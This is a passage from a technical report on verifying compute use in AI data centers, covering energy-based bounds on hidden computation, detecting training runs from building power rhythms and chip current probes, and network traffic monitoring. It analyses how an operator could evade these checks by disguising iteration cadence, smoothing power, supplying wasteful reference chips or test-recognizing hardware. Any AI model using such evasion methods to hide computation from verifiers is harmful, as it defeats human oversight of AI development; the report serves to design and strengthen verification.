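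Suppose the declared work did run. The verifier can object only if the chip used more energy than an honest operator might have used, so it has to allow for the most expensive honest case:

highest innocent reading = r_high × declared operations + highest overhead.

A cheat does the same declared work at the lowest possible cost, r_low, and keeps the overhead as low as it can. It can spend everything between its actual use and the highest innocent reading on hidden work. If each hidden operation costs at least r_hidden, then

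hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead slack] ÷ r_hidden,

where the overhead slack is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy.

It helps to express everything as a fraction of the chip's capacity, the number of operations it could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format. If declared work fills a fraction h of that capacity, the energy budget allows hidden work of

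β_energy = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + overhead slack ÷ (r_hidden × capacity).

More declared work means more room to cheat, because the verifier is unsure of the cost of every declared operation.

Hidden work also has to fit on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the time, which leaves 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, the chip gets through more operations in that time. With γ (gamma) as the ratio of the two peak speeds,

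β_capacity = (1 − h) × γ.

The bound β is the smaller of the two limits. A nearly idle chip has plenty of time for hidden work but little energy to spare, and a fully occupied chip has no time for it. The operator's best choice of h lies between these extremes, where the two limits are equal.

### From 1.16 in theory to 0.41 in practice

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that declared work used 16-bit floating point, a common format for training. Each operation in that format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules on the A100.

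The overhead is the power the chip draws with no work running, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts across states from completely cold to just after a heavy job. Allowing 5 percent at each end for meter error gave a slack of 41.2 watts.

To estimate the energy used per hidden operation, the team ran a fixed burst of declared work within a ten-second window, added increasing numbers of int8 multiplications, and measured how fast the energy rose. The slope was 0.53 pJ per operation, and they used the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have attributed to the hidden work some energy that the chip uses anyway.

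The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit floating point and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2. Putting in the numbers,

β_energy = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26

β_capacity = 2 × (1 − h).

(The picojoules and the trillions cancel.) The two are equal when h is 0.42, which gives β = 1.16. In this worst case, the chip spends 42 percent of its time on declared work and 58 percent on hidden int8 operations, which run twice as fast, so β can exceed 1. If the hidden work must also use 16-bit floating point, the worst-case β falls to 0.66.

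An operator may not be able to hide as much computation as the formula allows. The formula assumes the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least energy, and nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve all three. It also uses the advertised peak speeds. With the speeds that the team's own programs reached, where int8 was only 1.25 times as fast, β would be 0.91.

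To test how much computation a cheat could hide in practice, the team compared pairs of runs on another A100 that performed the same declared operations. The cheating run used data that took less energy to process than the honest run's data, and added enough int8 work to make up the difference. It passed if its energy stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average. The most successful cheating run narrowly passed with hidden work using 0.41 of the chip's capacity and declared work using 0.216. For that amount of declared work, the formula allows up to 0.72 to be hidden.

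The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. Even the lower figure is too high for a verifier to rule out a large secret run with a power meter alone. However, the hidden operations in the test used only 0.54 pJ each, about as much as multiplying zeros. If each had used as much energy as the team later measured for more realistic work, the same spare energy would have supported roughly 0.09 of capacity.

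### What further checks could achieve

Re-execution could narrow the range of possible energy use for declared work. The verifier runs the work on its own A100 with the same data and measures the energy, so the operator can no longer claim that data that takes little energy to process takes a lot. The 1.09 pJ range shrinks to the difference in energy use between the two parties' hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 pJ. This lowers β to 0.34.

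They based that assumption on three more A100s, whose measured costs agreed to within 2 or 3 percent. A gap of 0.2 pJ, their figure for hardware from different vendors, would give about 0.54. Larger samples suggest some caution even for chips of the same model. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, timed identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centers and found that speeds differed by 1.6 to 14 percent, depending on the type of GPU and where it was installed. Among the A100s, clock speeds differed by 500 MHz and power by 140 watts. Speed isn't the same as energy per operation, and differences between individual chips would partly average out across a fleet. But a small cluster in a cooler room could still differ from the rest of the fleet.

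A bigger difficulty is that the verifier has to know the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the operator can run the work at a lower clock and voltage than the verifier expects, and the verifier has to allow for the assumed factor of 1.5 again. The bound is then about 1, so re-execution has achieved almost nothing. The operator's reported settings wouldn't be enough, because the clock also depends on the data. *ZYFA* (2026) reports that an AMD MI355X ran the same loop of 8-bit multiplications at 2.34 GHz on constant values and at 1.91 to 1.97 GHz on random ones, even though it stayed below its power limit.

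Kimpson and colleagues see three possible ways to establish the clock speed. The chip could attest to it, the facility could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None is ready to deploy. The antenna is probably the most interesting for a self-operated fleet because it doesn't rely on the operator's chip or software.

The next reduction in β comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. Multiplying zeros uses little energy but trains nothing. The team took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to int8 and ran it on real text in two configurations. The more efficient one used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, five times the earlier figure. If hidden work needs at least this much energy, β falls to 0.071. The verifier can't check that condition because it can't see the hidden work. The layer also came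 from a model that was already trained, so hidden training could use a different amount of energy.

The last reduction rules out the cold state, because a chip that is busy throughout the period, with its data in memory, can't have the low overhead of a cold chip. This cuts the slack from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the bound β to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70 percent of the remaining slack, and a trusted direct measurement of it would halve β again, to an estimated 0.030.

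These reductions build on one another, so a verifier can use 0.059 only if it can justify every assumption behind them. Without a way to observe the clock, the verifier is left with a figure near 1. It might reasonably assume that a secret training run would use 16-bit formats, which the paper describes as likely for a frontier model, and so start from 0.66.

### The same figures for a fleet

The example fleet only illustrates the possible scale, because Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to bound hidden computation across a whole facility. Such a bound would have to account for the operator's freedom to divide declared work among many chips, and for the varying power consumption of the cooling and power equipment those chips share.

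The fleet's peak is 10^20 operations per second. If the single-chip figures applied to all 100,000 accelerators, the time needed to accumulate 10^26 hidden operations would be

10^26 ÷ (β × 10^20) = 10^6 ÷ β seconds.

| What the verifier has | β | Time to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed number format, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 10 days |
| The same, most that a real test hid | 0.41 | 28 days |
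| Re-execution at an observed clock speed | 0.34 | 34 days |
| Also: hidden work costs at least as much as the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | 163 days |
| Also: overhead of a chip in continuous use | 0.059 | 196 days |

These are hardware operations in any number format, including repeated and useless ones, so they are not equivalent to training FLOPs. The old American threshold did count integer operations, but 10^26 useless operations would not produce a model. The 10 days in the top row are also fewer than the 29 days the fleet would need to do a 10^26 run openly at 40 percent utilization. The theoretical bound therefore overstates how much training a cheat could hide.

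Even in the bottom row, a patient operator could pass 10^26 operations within a year, so a verifier relying on power readings would have to check each month and also limit the total over a long period.

### Idle chips and chips without power

Pausing the declared work removes most of the uncertainty, because setting h to zero in the formula leaves only the overhead term, 0.26. But a verifier who sees a chip drawing 100 watts still can't tell whether it needs all 100 to idle, or idles on 59 and uses the other 41 for hidden computation. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 41.2 watts is enough for 81 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of the A100's peak. At that rate, the example fleet could perform 10^26 hidden operations in about 45 days.

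A verifier could argue for a lower figure when the pause is long, because the highest idle reading came just after a heavy job, and idle power fell from 96.2 to 76.5 watts within five measurements. Using the median for each idle state reduces the slack to 23.9 watts and the remainder to 0.15. If hidden work also has to use as much energy as the measured transformer blocks, the original slack of 41.2 watts would leave only 0.05.

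Switching the chips off avoids the argument over overhead, because chips without power have no overhead to estimate and can't do any hidden computation. Leaving them on standby would make restarting quicker, but the verifier would lose most of the advantage of a pause.

### How far the measurements apply

All the measurements come from the on-chip energy counter of one GPU model, in one cluster, with one Nvidia driver version. Relying on that counter is acceptable in a laboratory, where nobody is cheating. However, Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it on the A100, and the 5 percent allowance comes from the documentation for much older GPUs. A verifier's meter would sit further from the chip and include power lost in conversion and cooling, which would widen the overhead slack. The clock speed stayed within 3 percent of its middle value during the main measurements, so an operator free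 to change it could probably achieve a wider range of energy use than the formula assumed.

Newer chips may let a cheat hide more computation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports measured speeds on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of about 1,930 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit one. That makes γ equal to 4, which would raise β from 1.16 to 1.56 if the A100's other numbers stayed the same.

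Those other numbers would change too. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that a smaller Blackwell chip drew under 17 watts in a 4-bit test and about 46 in an 8-bit one, so hidden operations would probably use less power. Secret training also seems less likely to need 16-bit numbers on chips whose 4-bit formats are partly intended for training.

The calculation uses only the total energy over a period. Real chips can't change their power arbitrarily from one moment to the next, so a verifier who also studied when the power was drawn, including the rhythm of training, might be able to rule out some schedules that the formula allows.

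### When the operator makes the reference chip

Re-execution requires a chip of the same kind as the operator's. A verifier can easily buy an A100 from a dealer who doesn't know what it is for. But if the operator designs accelerators for its own use, the verifier would normally have to get one from the company it is inspecting.

The operator would gain from supplying a reference chip that wastes energy. If that chip used 0.2 pJ more per operation than those in the data center, the verifier would overestimate the energy used by the declared work, and the operator could use the difference for hidden computation. In the A100 calculation, this gap raises β from 0.34 to 0.54.

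The operator might not even have to alter the chip. *GEM* (2026) measured language models running on Amazon's Trainium and on AMD and Nvidia chips. It found lasting differences in speed between devices of the same type, with the same devices remaining fastest and slowest when the workload changed. If energy use varies in a similar way, the operator could test a few thousand chips and send the verifier the least efficient ones. The verifier could prevent this by choosing the reference chips at random from the operator's racks.

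Random selection wouldn't help if every chip contained a hidden function that recognized a test and changed the voltage. Baker and colleagues offer partial remedies for this kind of backdoor. The operator could convert its program to run on hardware the verifier trusts, which would show whether the results are right. But a different chip uses a different amount of energy, so this helps little with the power calculation. The verifier could model the chip from physical measurements and look for unexplained power use. It could also simulate the chip's circuits on trusted machines, but one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times, which limits simulation to very small samples.

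They also point out that the verifier has some advantages in its own laboratory. It can surround the suspect accelerator with processors and network equipment from suppliers it trusts, protect it from outside interference, and compare its results with those of other hardware. It could also have a small number of corrected chips made, which would be far cheaper than replacing the operator's whole fleet.

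Google's outside sales of TPUs would help here too, since a chip obtained from a customer is one that Google hadn't selected for inspection. It would still have Google's circuit design and probably Google's software.

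## Telling training from inference by its power pattern

A large training run makes a whole building's power draw rise and fall in a steady rhythm, often about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because most of its chips work independently of one another. A verifier can detect this difference by taking several power readings a second, but not from total energy use alone.

### Why training pulses and inference doesn't

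Training proceeds in iterations. In each one, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange and combine these corrections, update the weights and start again. The calculation uses much more power than the exchange. Since no chip can begin the next iteration until the slowest one has finished, thousands of chips switch between the two phases together. The resulting regular rise and fall in power is called the iteration cadence.

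*EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, reports that an H100's power falls by 80 percent almost instantly when communication begins. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes the same effect in Google's data centers, where the power drawn by clusters dedicated to machine learning can swing by tens of megawatts as often as every few seconds, for weeks or months.

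In inference, requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the serving software adds and removes them at every step. One server's busy moment therefore tends to coincide with another's quiet one. Suppose the power of each accelerator in the example fleet varies by 100 watts. If all the chips move in step, the building's power varies by

100,000 × 100 W = 10 MW.

If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the typical total is

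√100,000 × 100 W ≈ 32 kW.

In practice, inference often spreads one copy of a model over several chips, whose power draw rises and falls together. With groups of 64 chips, the total swing would be about 250 kW, still only a fortieth of the swing from training. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not produce the repeated, building-wide fluctuations seen in training.

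### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm. They tested it on simulated data because measurements from real facilities of this size are proprietary. In the simulated building, one large job has 90 percent of the peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of finished models) share the rest. The detector has to classify the large job as training or inference from five minutes of meter readings.

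Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu's earlier work on power grid stability. In that model, iterations repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, the computing phase fills 55 to 80 percent of each one, and power drops by about 30 percent during communication. Kimpson and colleagues added a gradual drift in the cadence, since one overheating chip or congested network link can slow an entire run for seconds to hours. They had to write the inference model themselves, and they made it deliberately noisy, with more total variation than training in the relevant range but no steady rhythm.

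Drift defeats the obvious test, which is to look for a peak at one frequency over the whole recording. The researchers instead borrowed a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the median for that frame.
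3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much.
4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score is

(sum of log strengths along the path − steps between neighboring frequencies) ÷ number of frames.

A path can therefore follow a drifting rhythm, but it loses a point for each step to a neighboring frequency. In random noise the strongest frequency keeps jumping, and the penalties cancel most of what a path could gain by following it. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1 percent of simulated recordings without the large training run exceeded. A typical inference recording scored 0.73.

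When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs at every level of drift tested, and all of them at moderate drift. The search for a single fixed frequency found 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 percent when the cadence typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The detector may miss some real training runs because it looks only for iterations lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Google's figure of "every few seconds" could fall outside that range. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) used recordings of small training jobs whose iterations took 10 to 16 seconds. A verifier could search for longer iterations by using longer frames.

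### How fast the meter has to be

Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection to 32 percent, even with 20 readings a second. If an iteration takes one second, every one-second average covers exactly one high phase and one low phase, so all the averages are the same.

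Two readings a second is enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast variations in power. Without a filter, iterations that repeat more than once a second appear in the data as a slower rhythm, which the detector can still find. Many meters filter out these variations to avoid misleading readings, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Electrical instruments can easily meet these requirements, but ordinary records fall far short of them. Parshall explains that a utility meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, adds the results to a running total and usually stores only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. If each iteration takes one second, a stored figure averages power over 900 iterations.

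| Record | Usual interval | Enough for a one-second rhythm? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial utility meter | 15 minutes | No |
| Google's power distribution meters | 5 minutes | No |
| Meta's rack power supplies, as logged | A few seconds, from one-second averages | No |
| Utility's control system reading a local power line | A few seconds | No |
| Modern protective relay on such a line, if configured | Up to 60 readings a second | Yes |

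The existing hardware, including Meta's rack supplies, is often fast enough, but its readings are saved too infrequently. Parshall lists one commercial meter that can stream 3,000 samples a second, but found that outside pilot projects, no American utility collects data from commercial customers faster than once a second. For a few large data centers, the simplest solution is for the verifier to install its own meters.

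### What hiding the rhythm costs

An operator that knows about the detector can make its training iterations less regular. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight general ways of disturbing or disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the detector still flagged at least 95 percent of five-minute recordings. Irregular pauses hid at most 24 percent of recordings, and training took 159 percent longer at the setting that hid that many.

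Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid most of the recordings. The strongest version hid 73 percent. The chips ran as fast as before, but the model learned less from each piece of data. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens (short pieces of text). The strongest version needed 93 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same result. Another version hid 55 percent of the recordings and needed 267 percent more computation.

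For the example fleet, a run of 10^26 operations that normally takes 29 days would take 56 days with the smaller slowdown and 106 with the larger one. A longer run gives the verifier more time to notice it and uses more chip-hours, which are harder to hide in the compute accounts.

None of the disguises tested was both effective and low in overhead. The measured overheads may not apply to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. Retuning the training settings in the same study reduced the lower figure to 81 percent, and a developer with a strong reason to hide might find a method with less overhead.

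### Why repeated observation helps

A frontier run lasts for weeks, so the operator has to avoid detection in thousands of five-minute recordings. Suppose each recording had a 73 percent chance of escaping and the chances were independent. The probability of escaping for an hour, or 12 recordings, would be

0.73^12 ≈ 0.02.

A verifier must combine evidence across recordings before accusing the operator, using a method that keeps the overall false-alarm rate low. If each recording has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest operator's building would produce about three alarms a day from its 288 recordings.

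Kimpson and colleagues did this by giving each recording a number based on how unusual its score was. If only a fraction p of training-free recordings scored as high, the number is

1 ÷ (2√p).

A score that only 1 percent of recordings without a large training run would reach gives 5, while a score that half of them would reach (p = 0.5) gives 0.71. The verifier multiplies these numbers together as recordings come in and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. Five recordings in a row at the 1 percent level would be enough. If a building has no large training run and its recordings are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, the test raised three alarms.

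Against the strongest disguise, the test flagged 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Within six hours, it flagged every run that used the other version, which had an overhead of 267 percent.

The remaining 13 percent are a serious problem, partly because successive recordings of one run aren't independent. A run that is hard to detect at noon is usually still hard to detect at midnight. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its cadence. The simulation chose the cadence at random, but a real operator could choose one that is hard to detect and would probably escape detection more than 13 percent of the time. The verifier could also improve its detector. A version that adds up the evidence from every possible path detected the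 strongest disguise in 36 percent of recordings, up from 28 percent.

### A probe on the chip's power cable

Measuring closer to the chip gives much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and took about ten million samples a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and was right 97 percent of the time on models that weren't in its training data.

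A single GPU doesn't pause to communicate with other chips, and those pauses make a data center's power draw rise and fall during training. The main clue in these recordings was the optimizer update, a step at the end of each training iteration that changes the model's weights and doesn't occur in inference. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip draws less power than during the calculations before it.

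Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they tried to make training look like inference. They used four methods, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the models for which they reported the slowdown. To simulate a verifier facing an unfamiliar method, they tested the classifier on each method after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training for three of the methods. It detected only 48 to 88 percent for the method that mixes a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

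Adding a check for the brief dip in power during the optimizer update raised detection of the last method to at least 98 percent. However, the researchers designed the check after finding the weakness, and an operator could respond by disguising the dip. Since LoRA can change a model only in limited ways, this weakness probably matters more for rules on fine-tuning than for rules on training large models from scratch.

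Classifiers like this can also mistake inference for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded another H200 and tried the version that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on disguised examples. It labeled every recording of a declared job that read users' prompts as training. Kimpson suggests comparing the chip's current with recordings of the operator's declared work and investigating anything that looks different. The paper tests this method, a practical version of the signature matching that Baker and colleagues proposed. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the method found all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work and idling.

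The method relies on reference recordings that show only declared work, which are hard to get when the operator controls the chip. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work, so there would have been no sign of a problem. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings, then test the monitor on known examples of training. The verifier also needs a reference for every kind of declared work. Kimpson used one small model on one GPU, whereas a company like Google runs many models under constantly changing demand.

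The main drawback of measuring at the chip is coverage, since the example fleet would need 100,000 probes. At ten million samples a second and two bytes per sample, they would produce two terabytes every second. Slower sampling would reduce the data, and the classifier was still about 95 percent accurate at 38,000 samples a second, but that rate is thousands of times faster than a building meter needs. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

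Random sampling could reduce the number of probes. If a secret run occupied 60 percent of the fleet, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen chips was part of it would be 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. But the operator could see the probes and give those ten chips innocent work. To prevent this, the verifier might have to move the probes without warning, or install many identical boxes, only a few of which contain probes.

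TPUs raise another difficulty because they sit four to a board, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). A clamp on a board's supply would probably measure all four chips at once, and neither of the H200 studies tested one probe on several chips. Building meters seem better for continuous coverage, and probes could help investigate what the meters flag.

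### When the operator smooths its power

An operator has good reasons to smooth out the rhythmic power swings that help a verifier, even if it has nothing to hide. Gan and Ranganathan warn that these swings can wear out electrical equipment, trigger backup power supplies unnecessarily and break a data center's contract with its utility. Rapid oscillations can also make generators vibrate at their natural frequencies, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) notes that some requirements for connecting to the grid now limit oscillating demand.

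Google's TPU compiler finds the points in a program where power is likely to jump and balances the activity of the chip's main parts around them. In a test described by Gan and Ranganathan, this reduced power swings by nearly half and performance by less than 1 percent.

Halving the power swings probably wouldn't hide a training run. When Kimpson and colleagues suppressed half the variation in a band around the cadence, the detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. They also simulated an operator that raised power during pauses toward the computing-phase level, and the detector still found every run at every setting.

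Meta has gone further, using a program that gives the chips extra work during communication pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the training pulses on a region-scale training cluster. A power trace that looks flat could still contain a weak rhythm that a sensitive detector would pick up, but nobody has published a test of this.

Energy storage can flatten the load without giving the chips extra work. It discharges while the chips are computing and recharges while they communicate. Suppose each accelerator in the example fleet uses 900 watts for 0.7 seconds and 270 watts less for the next 0.3 seconds. To make the supply perfectly steady, each chip needs

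270 W × 0.3 × 0.7 s ≈ 57 joules of storage.

For all 100,000 chips, that is only 1.6 kilowatt-hours. Absorbing it fast enough is harder, because the store would have to take in up to 19 MW during each pause.

Equipment on this scale is already available. Nvidia puts 65 joules of storage per GPU in the power supplies of its GB300 racks, and says this largely eliminates variations in the power drawn from the grid. The chips in those racks may have larger power swings than those in the invented example, so the match with 57 joules is only approximate. Longer iterations need more storage, and a ten-second iteration with the same proportions would need about 570 joules per chip.

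*EasyRider* spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more, which would remove most of the rhythm from measurements outside the rack. Large batteries could do the same for a whole site. Ordinary data center backup batteries aren't suitable for constant charging and discharging, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), and controlling larger ones well enough remains an open problem. An operator that runs several training jobs can also smooth the total without storage by staggering the jobs so that their peaks don't coincide, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes.

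A verifier can counter energy storage by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still varies. Kimpson and colleagues point out that it could also meter the storage itself, because equipment that cancels a rhythm in the power draw has to charge and discharge at that same rhythm. This takes one more meter if a single battery serves the whole site, but one per rack if the storage is inside the racks. Google fits 64 TPUs in a rack, so a fleet of 100,000 TPUs would need about 1,560 meters.

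Moving the meter doesn't help against smoothing by software, because the chip itself then draws steadier power. This is a particular weakness for a fleet like Google's, where the firm under inspection writes the compiler. Banning smoothing would conflict with the needs of the grid, and if a rule instead required the operator to declare it, the declaration would be hard to check from outside. Gan and Ranganathan call for the industry to adopt standard solutions, including capacitor banks in racks and features on the chip, so the pattern will probably weaken at the building's meter.

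### Loads that look like training, and training that doesn't

The detector can also mistake other workloads for training. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that repeat like training but don't produce a trained model. These included inference requests sent in regular bursts, an unrelated program running in a loop, and a power controller switching up and down. Three classifiers that used more information than the original detector each labeled all five loads as training at least 97 percent of the time. Better software can't solve this, because no detector can distinguish two activities that produce the same power readings.

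Some ordinary inference may have a power pattern as regular as that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention groups of servers that only read prompts under steady demand, and large batch jobs, such as evaluating a model on thousands of questions. The verifier could keep a list of known rhythms at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But an operator that knew the list could hide training by running it at one of the listed frequencies.

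The background also changes over time. Parshall added recorded training jobs to real measurements from a university campus and set an alarm threshold that should have given about one false alarm a day. Most tests came close to that rate, but a few produced 7 to 13 times as many because the campus's own equipment behaved differently from week to week. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections, and the operator should have a chance to explain it.

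If the rules allow fine-tuning or small training runs, their power rhythms can also trigger the detector. The verifier would then have to estimate a run's energy use to judge whether it is too large, but total energy gives only a loose limit on hidden computation.

Google normally runs a mix of work on its TPUs. It describes installations in which researchers use the chips left over from the main training job for experiments and inference. Jouppi and colleagues report that jobs using about 2,000 chips are popular; the largest Ironwood system has 9,216. If each chip's power swings by 270 watts, a job of that size would change the power by about 0.55 MW, which could be hard to detect in a 100 MW building. Meters on individual switchboards would make the change easier to detect, but Google's optical switches let one job use racks from different parts of the system, so its power could be divided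 among several switchboards.

Kimpson and colleagues found every run even when they reduced the main job to as little as 20 percent of the building's computing power. But the rest of that power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, which may have helped trigger the detector. In a separate test with unrelated work, a training run that made up half the load was still easy to find.

Some training has no building-wide power rhythm. In DiLoCo, a method described by Parshall, separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and exchange updates only occasionally. Each group's power draw still pulses, but the groups don't have to pulse together, so with many small groups in one building, much of the variation would cancel out, as it does in inference. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an irregular run without strict synchronization, and their three classifiers identified between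 47 and 100 percent of the recordings as training.

One of Google's largest training runs, for Gemini 2.5, was synchronized across several TPU systems of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center, according to Jouppi and colleagues. The power draw of those data centers may well have risen and fallen at the same rate. If so, a verifier with meters at two sites could look for a shared rhythm, which would be much harder to explain as a coincidence than a rhythm at one site. No published study has tried this.

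### The missing test on a real building

The detection rates of 96 percent for open training and 87 percent for the strongest disguise come entirely from simulation. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements and confirmed with data-center engineers that it looked realistic, but they couldn't compare it in detail with a real facility. The false-alarm rate depends on their model of inference, which has not been checked against measured power. They also assumed that power supplies and wiring pass the rhythm on to the meter unchanged. When they instead removed nearly all the variation around the most common cadences, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent.

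Measurements on a single chip can't fill this gap. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the chip's power varied by only a few watts with each iteration, because most of the swing in a large run comes from chips waiting for one another. Parshall used real measurements from a campus, but the training jobs were small and were added to the recordings afterward. When such a job was spread evenly over the three wires of the supply, as a large data center's load usually is, its rhythm was mostly hidden by the background load. The job with the largest swing, about 3 percent of one building's load, was detected in every hour in winter and summer but in only 3 percent of hours in March.

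Google's published charts show that large TPU jobs can cause large power swings, but neither detection study used a TPU. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter. For a self-operated fleet, a verifier would also need weeks of high-frequency power readings from a building of TPUs running known workloads, both with and without Google's power smoothing.

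## Network traffic inside and between data centers

An operator can smooth out the power pulses of a training run, but its chips still have to exchange their corrections to the model, which usually moves far more data than answering questions in text. A verifier could use this difference by measuring how much data flows, copying samples of the data, or installing equipment that physically limits the flow. Each method works best on links deep inside the building, which are the hardest for the verifier to reach when the operator designed them.

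### The layers of an AI network

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three layers in Google's network for TPUs. Special links join the chips within a pod, a group of up to several thousand chips that can work as one machine. A network called Virgo joins pods to each other. Another network, Jupiter, connects the chips to storage and ordinary servers, and links separate sites for very large training runs. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that earlier TPUs used Google's general data-center network for traffic between pods.

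Google builds pods out of cubes of 64 chips, arranged four by four by four. Electrical cables join the chips inside a cube. Optical fibers run from its six faces to optical circuit switches, according to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026). Each face has 16 chips, so a cube has 96 of these links. *TPU v4* (2023) explains that the switches use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another and can change the connections in milliseconds. Google's software can therefore join cubes into systems of many sizes. The largest system of Ironwood chips, the generation before the current one, has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips.

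Links are much slower outside a pod than inside it. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 1,200 GB/s per chip for traffic within its pod, but only 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 12.5 GB/s, per chip for the data-center network.

| Link | Capacity per Ironwood chip | Access for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 7,380 GB/s | None without redesigning the chip package |
| Chip to chip inside a cube | 1,200 GB/s, shared with the links between cubes | Requires rewiring the rack |
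| Cube to cube inside a pod | Part of the same 1,200 GB/s | Possible on the fibers, 96 per cube |
| Chip to the data-center network | 12.5 GB/s | Possible at network cards and switches |
| Building to the outside world | Depends on the site | Easiest, with the fewest cables |

A training run that fits in one pod can keep its heaviest traffic off the data-center network. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a single Ironwood pod could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 136 days. A verifier who tapped only the data-center network might miss the exchange of updates altogether.

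A job's network traffic is easier to monitor in an Nvidia cluster than in a TPU pod. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard design with eight GPUs in each server. Each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s network card for traffic to other servers, and storage traffic uses a separate network. A job on more than eight GPUs has to send traffic through those cards. The equivalent place to monitor a TPU pod is the fiber between cubes, but the example fleet would have about 150,000 of these links, all using Google's own type of connection. In the TPU v4 design, each fiber also carries light in both directions, so a tap would have to separate the two. The optical switches can't count the traffic because their mirrors redirect light without reading the data in it.

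### Measuring how much data flows

Ordinary network switches count the bytes that pass through them. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that one organization used to develop language models, shows why these counts are hard to interpret. The switches added up all the traffic in a pod, so the researchers couldn't attribute it to individual jobs. During one job, traffic between the switches and the servers varied from about 255 to 627 GB/s within a few seconds, partly because another job was using the same pod. The cluster's regular monitoring took readings only once a minute, which smoothed out the bursts within each training iteration.

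Google has much finer measurements. Siman-Tov and Singh show that training traffic arrives in bursts lasting less than a millisecond at full link speed, and report that Google monitors its network at that time scale. These readings would probably show the rhythm of a training run at least as clearly as a power meter would. Because the operator produces them, a verifier would need independent counters on at least some of the same links.

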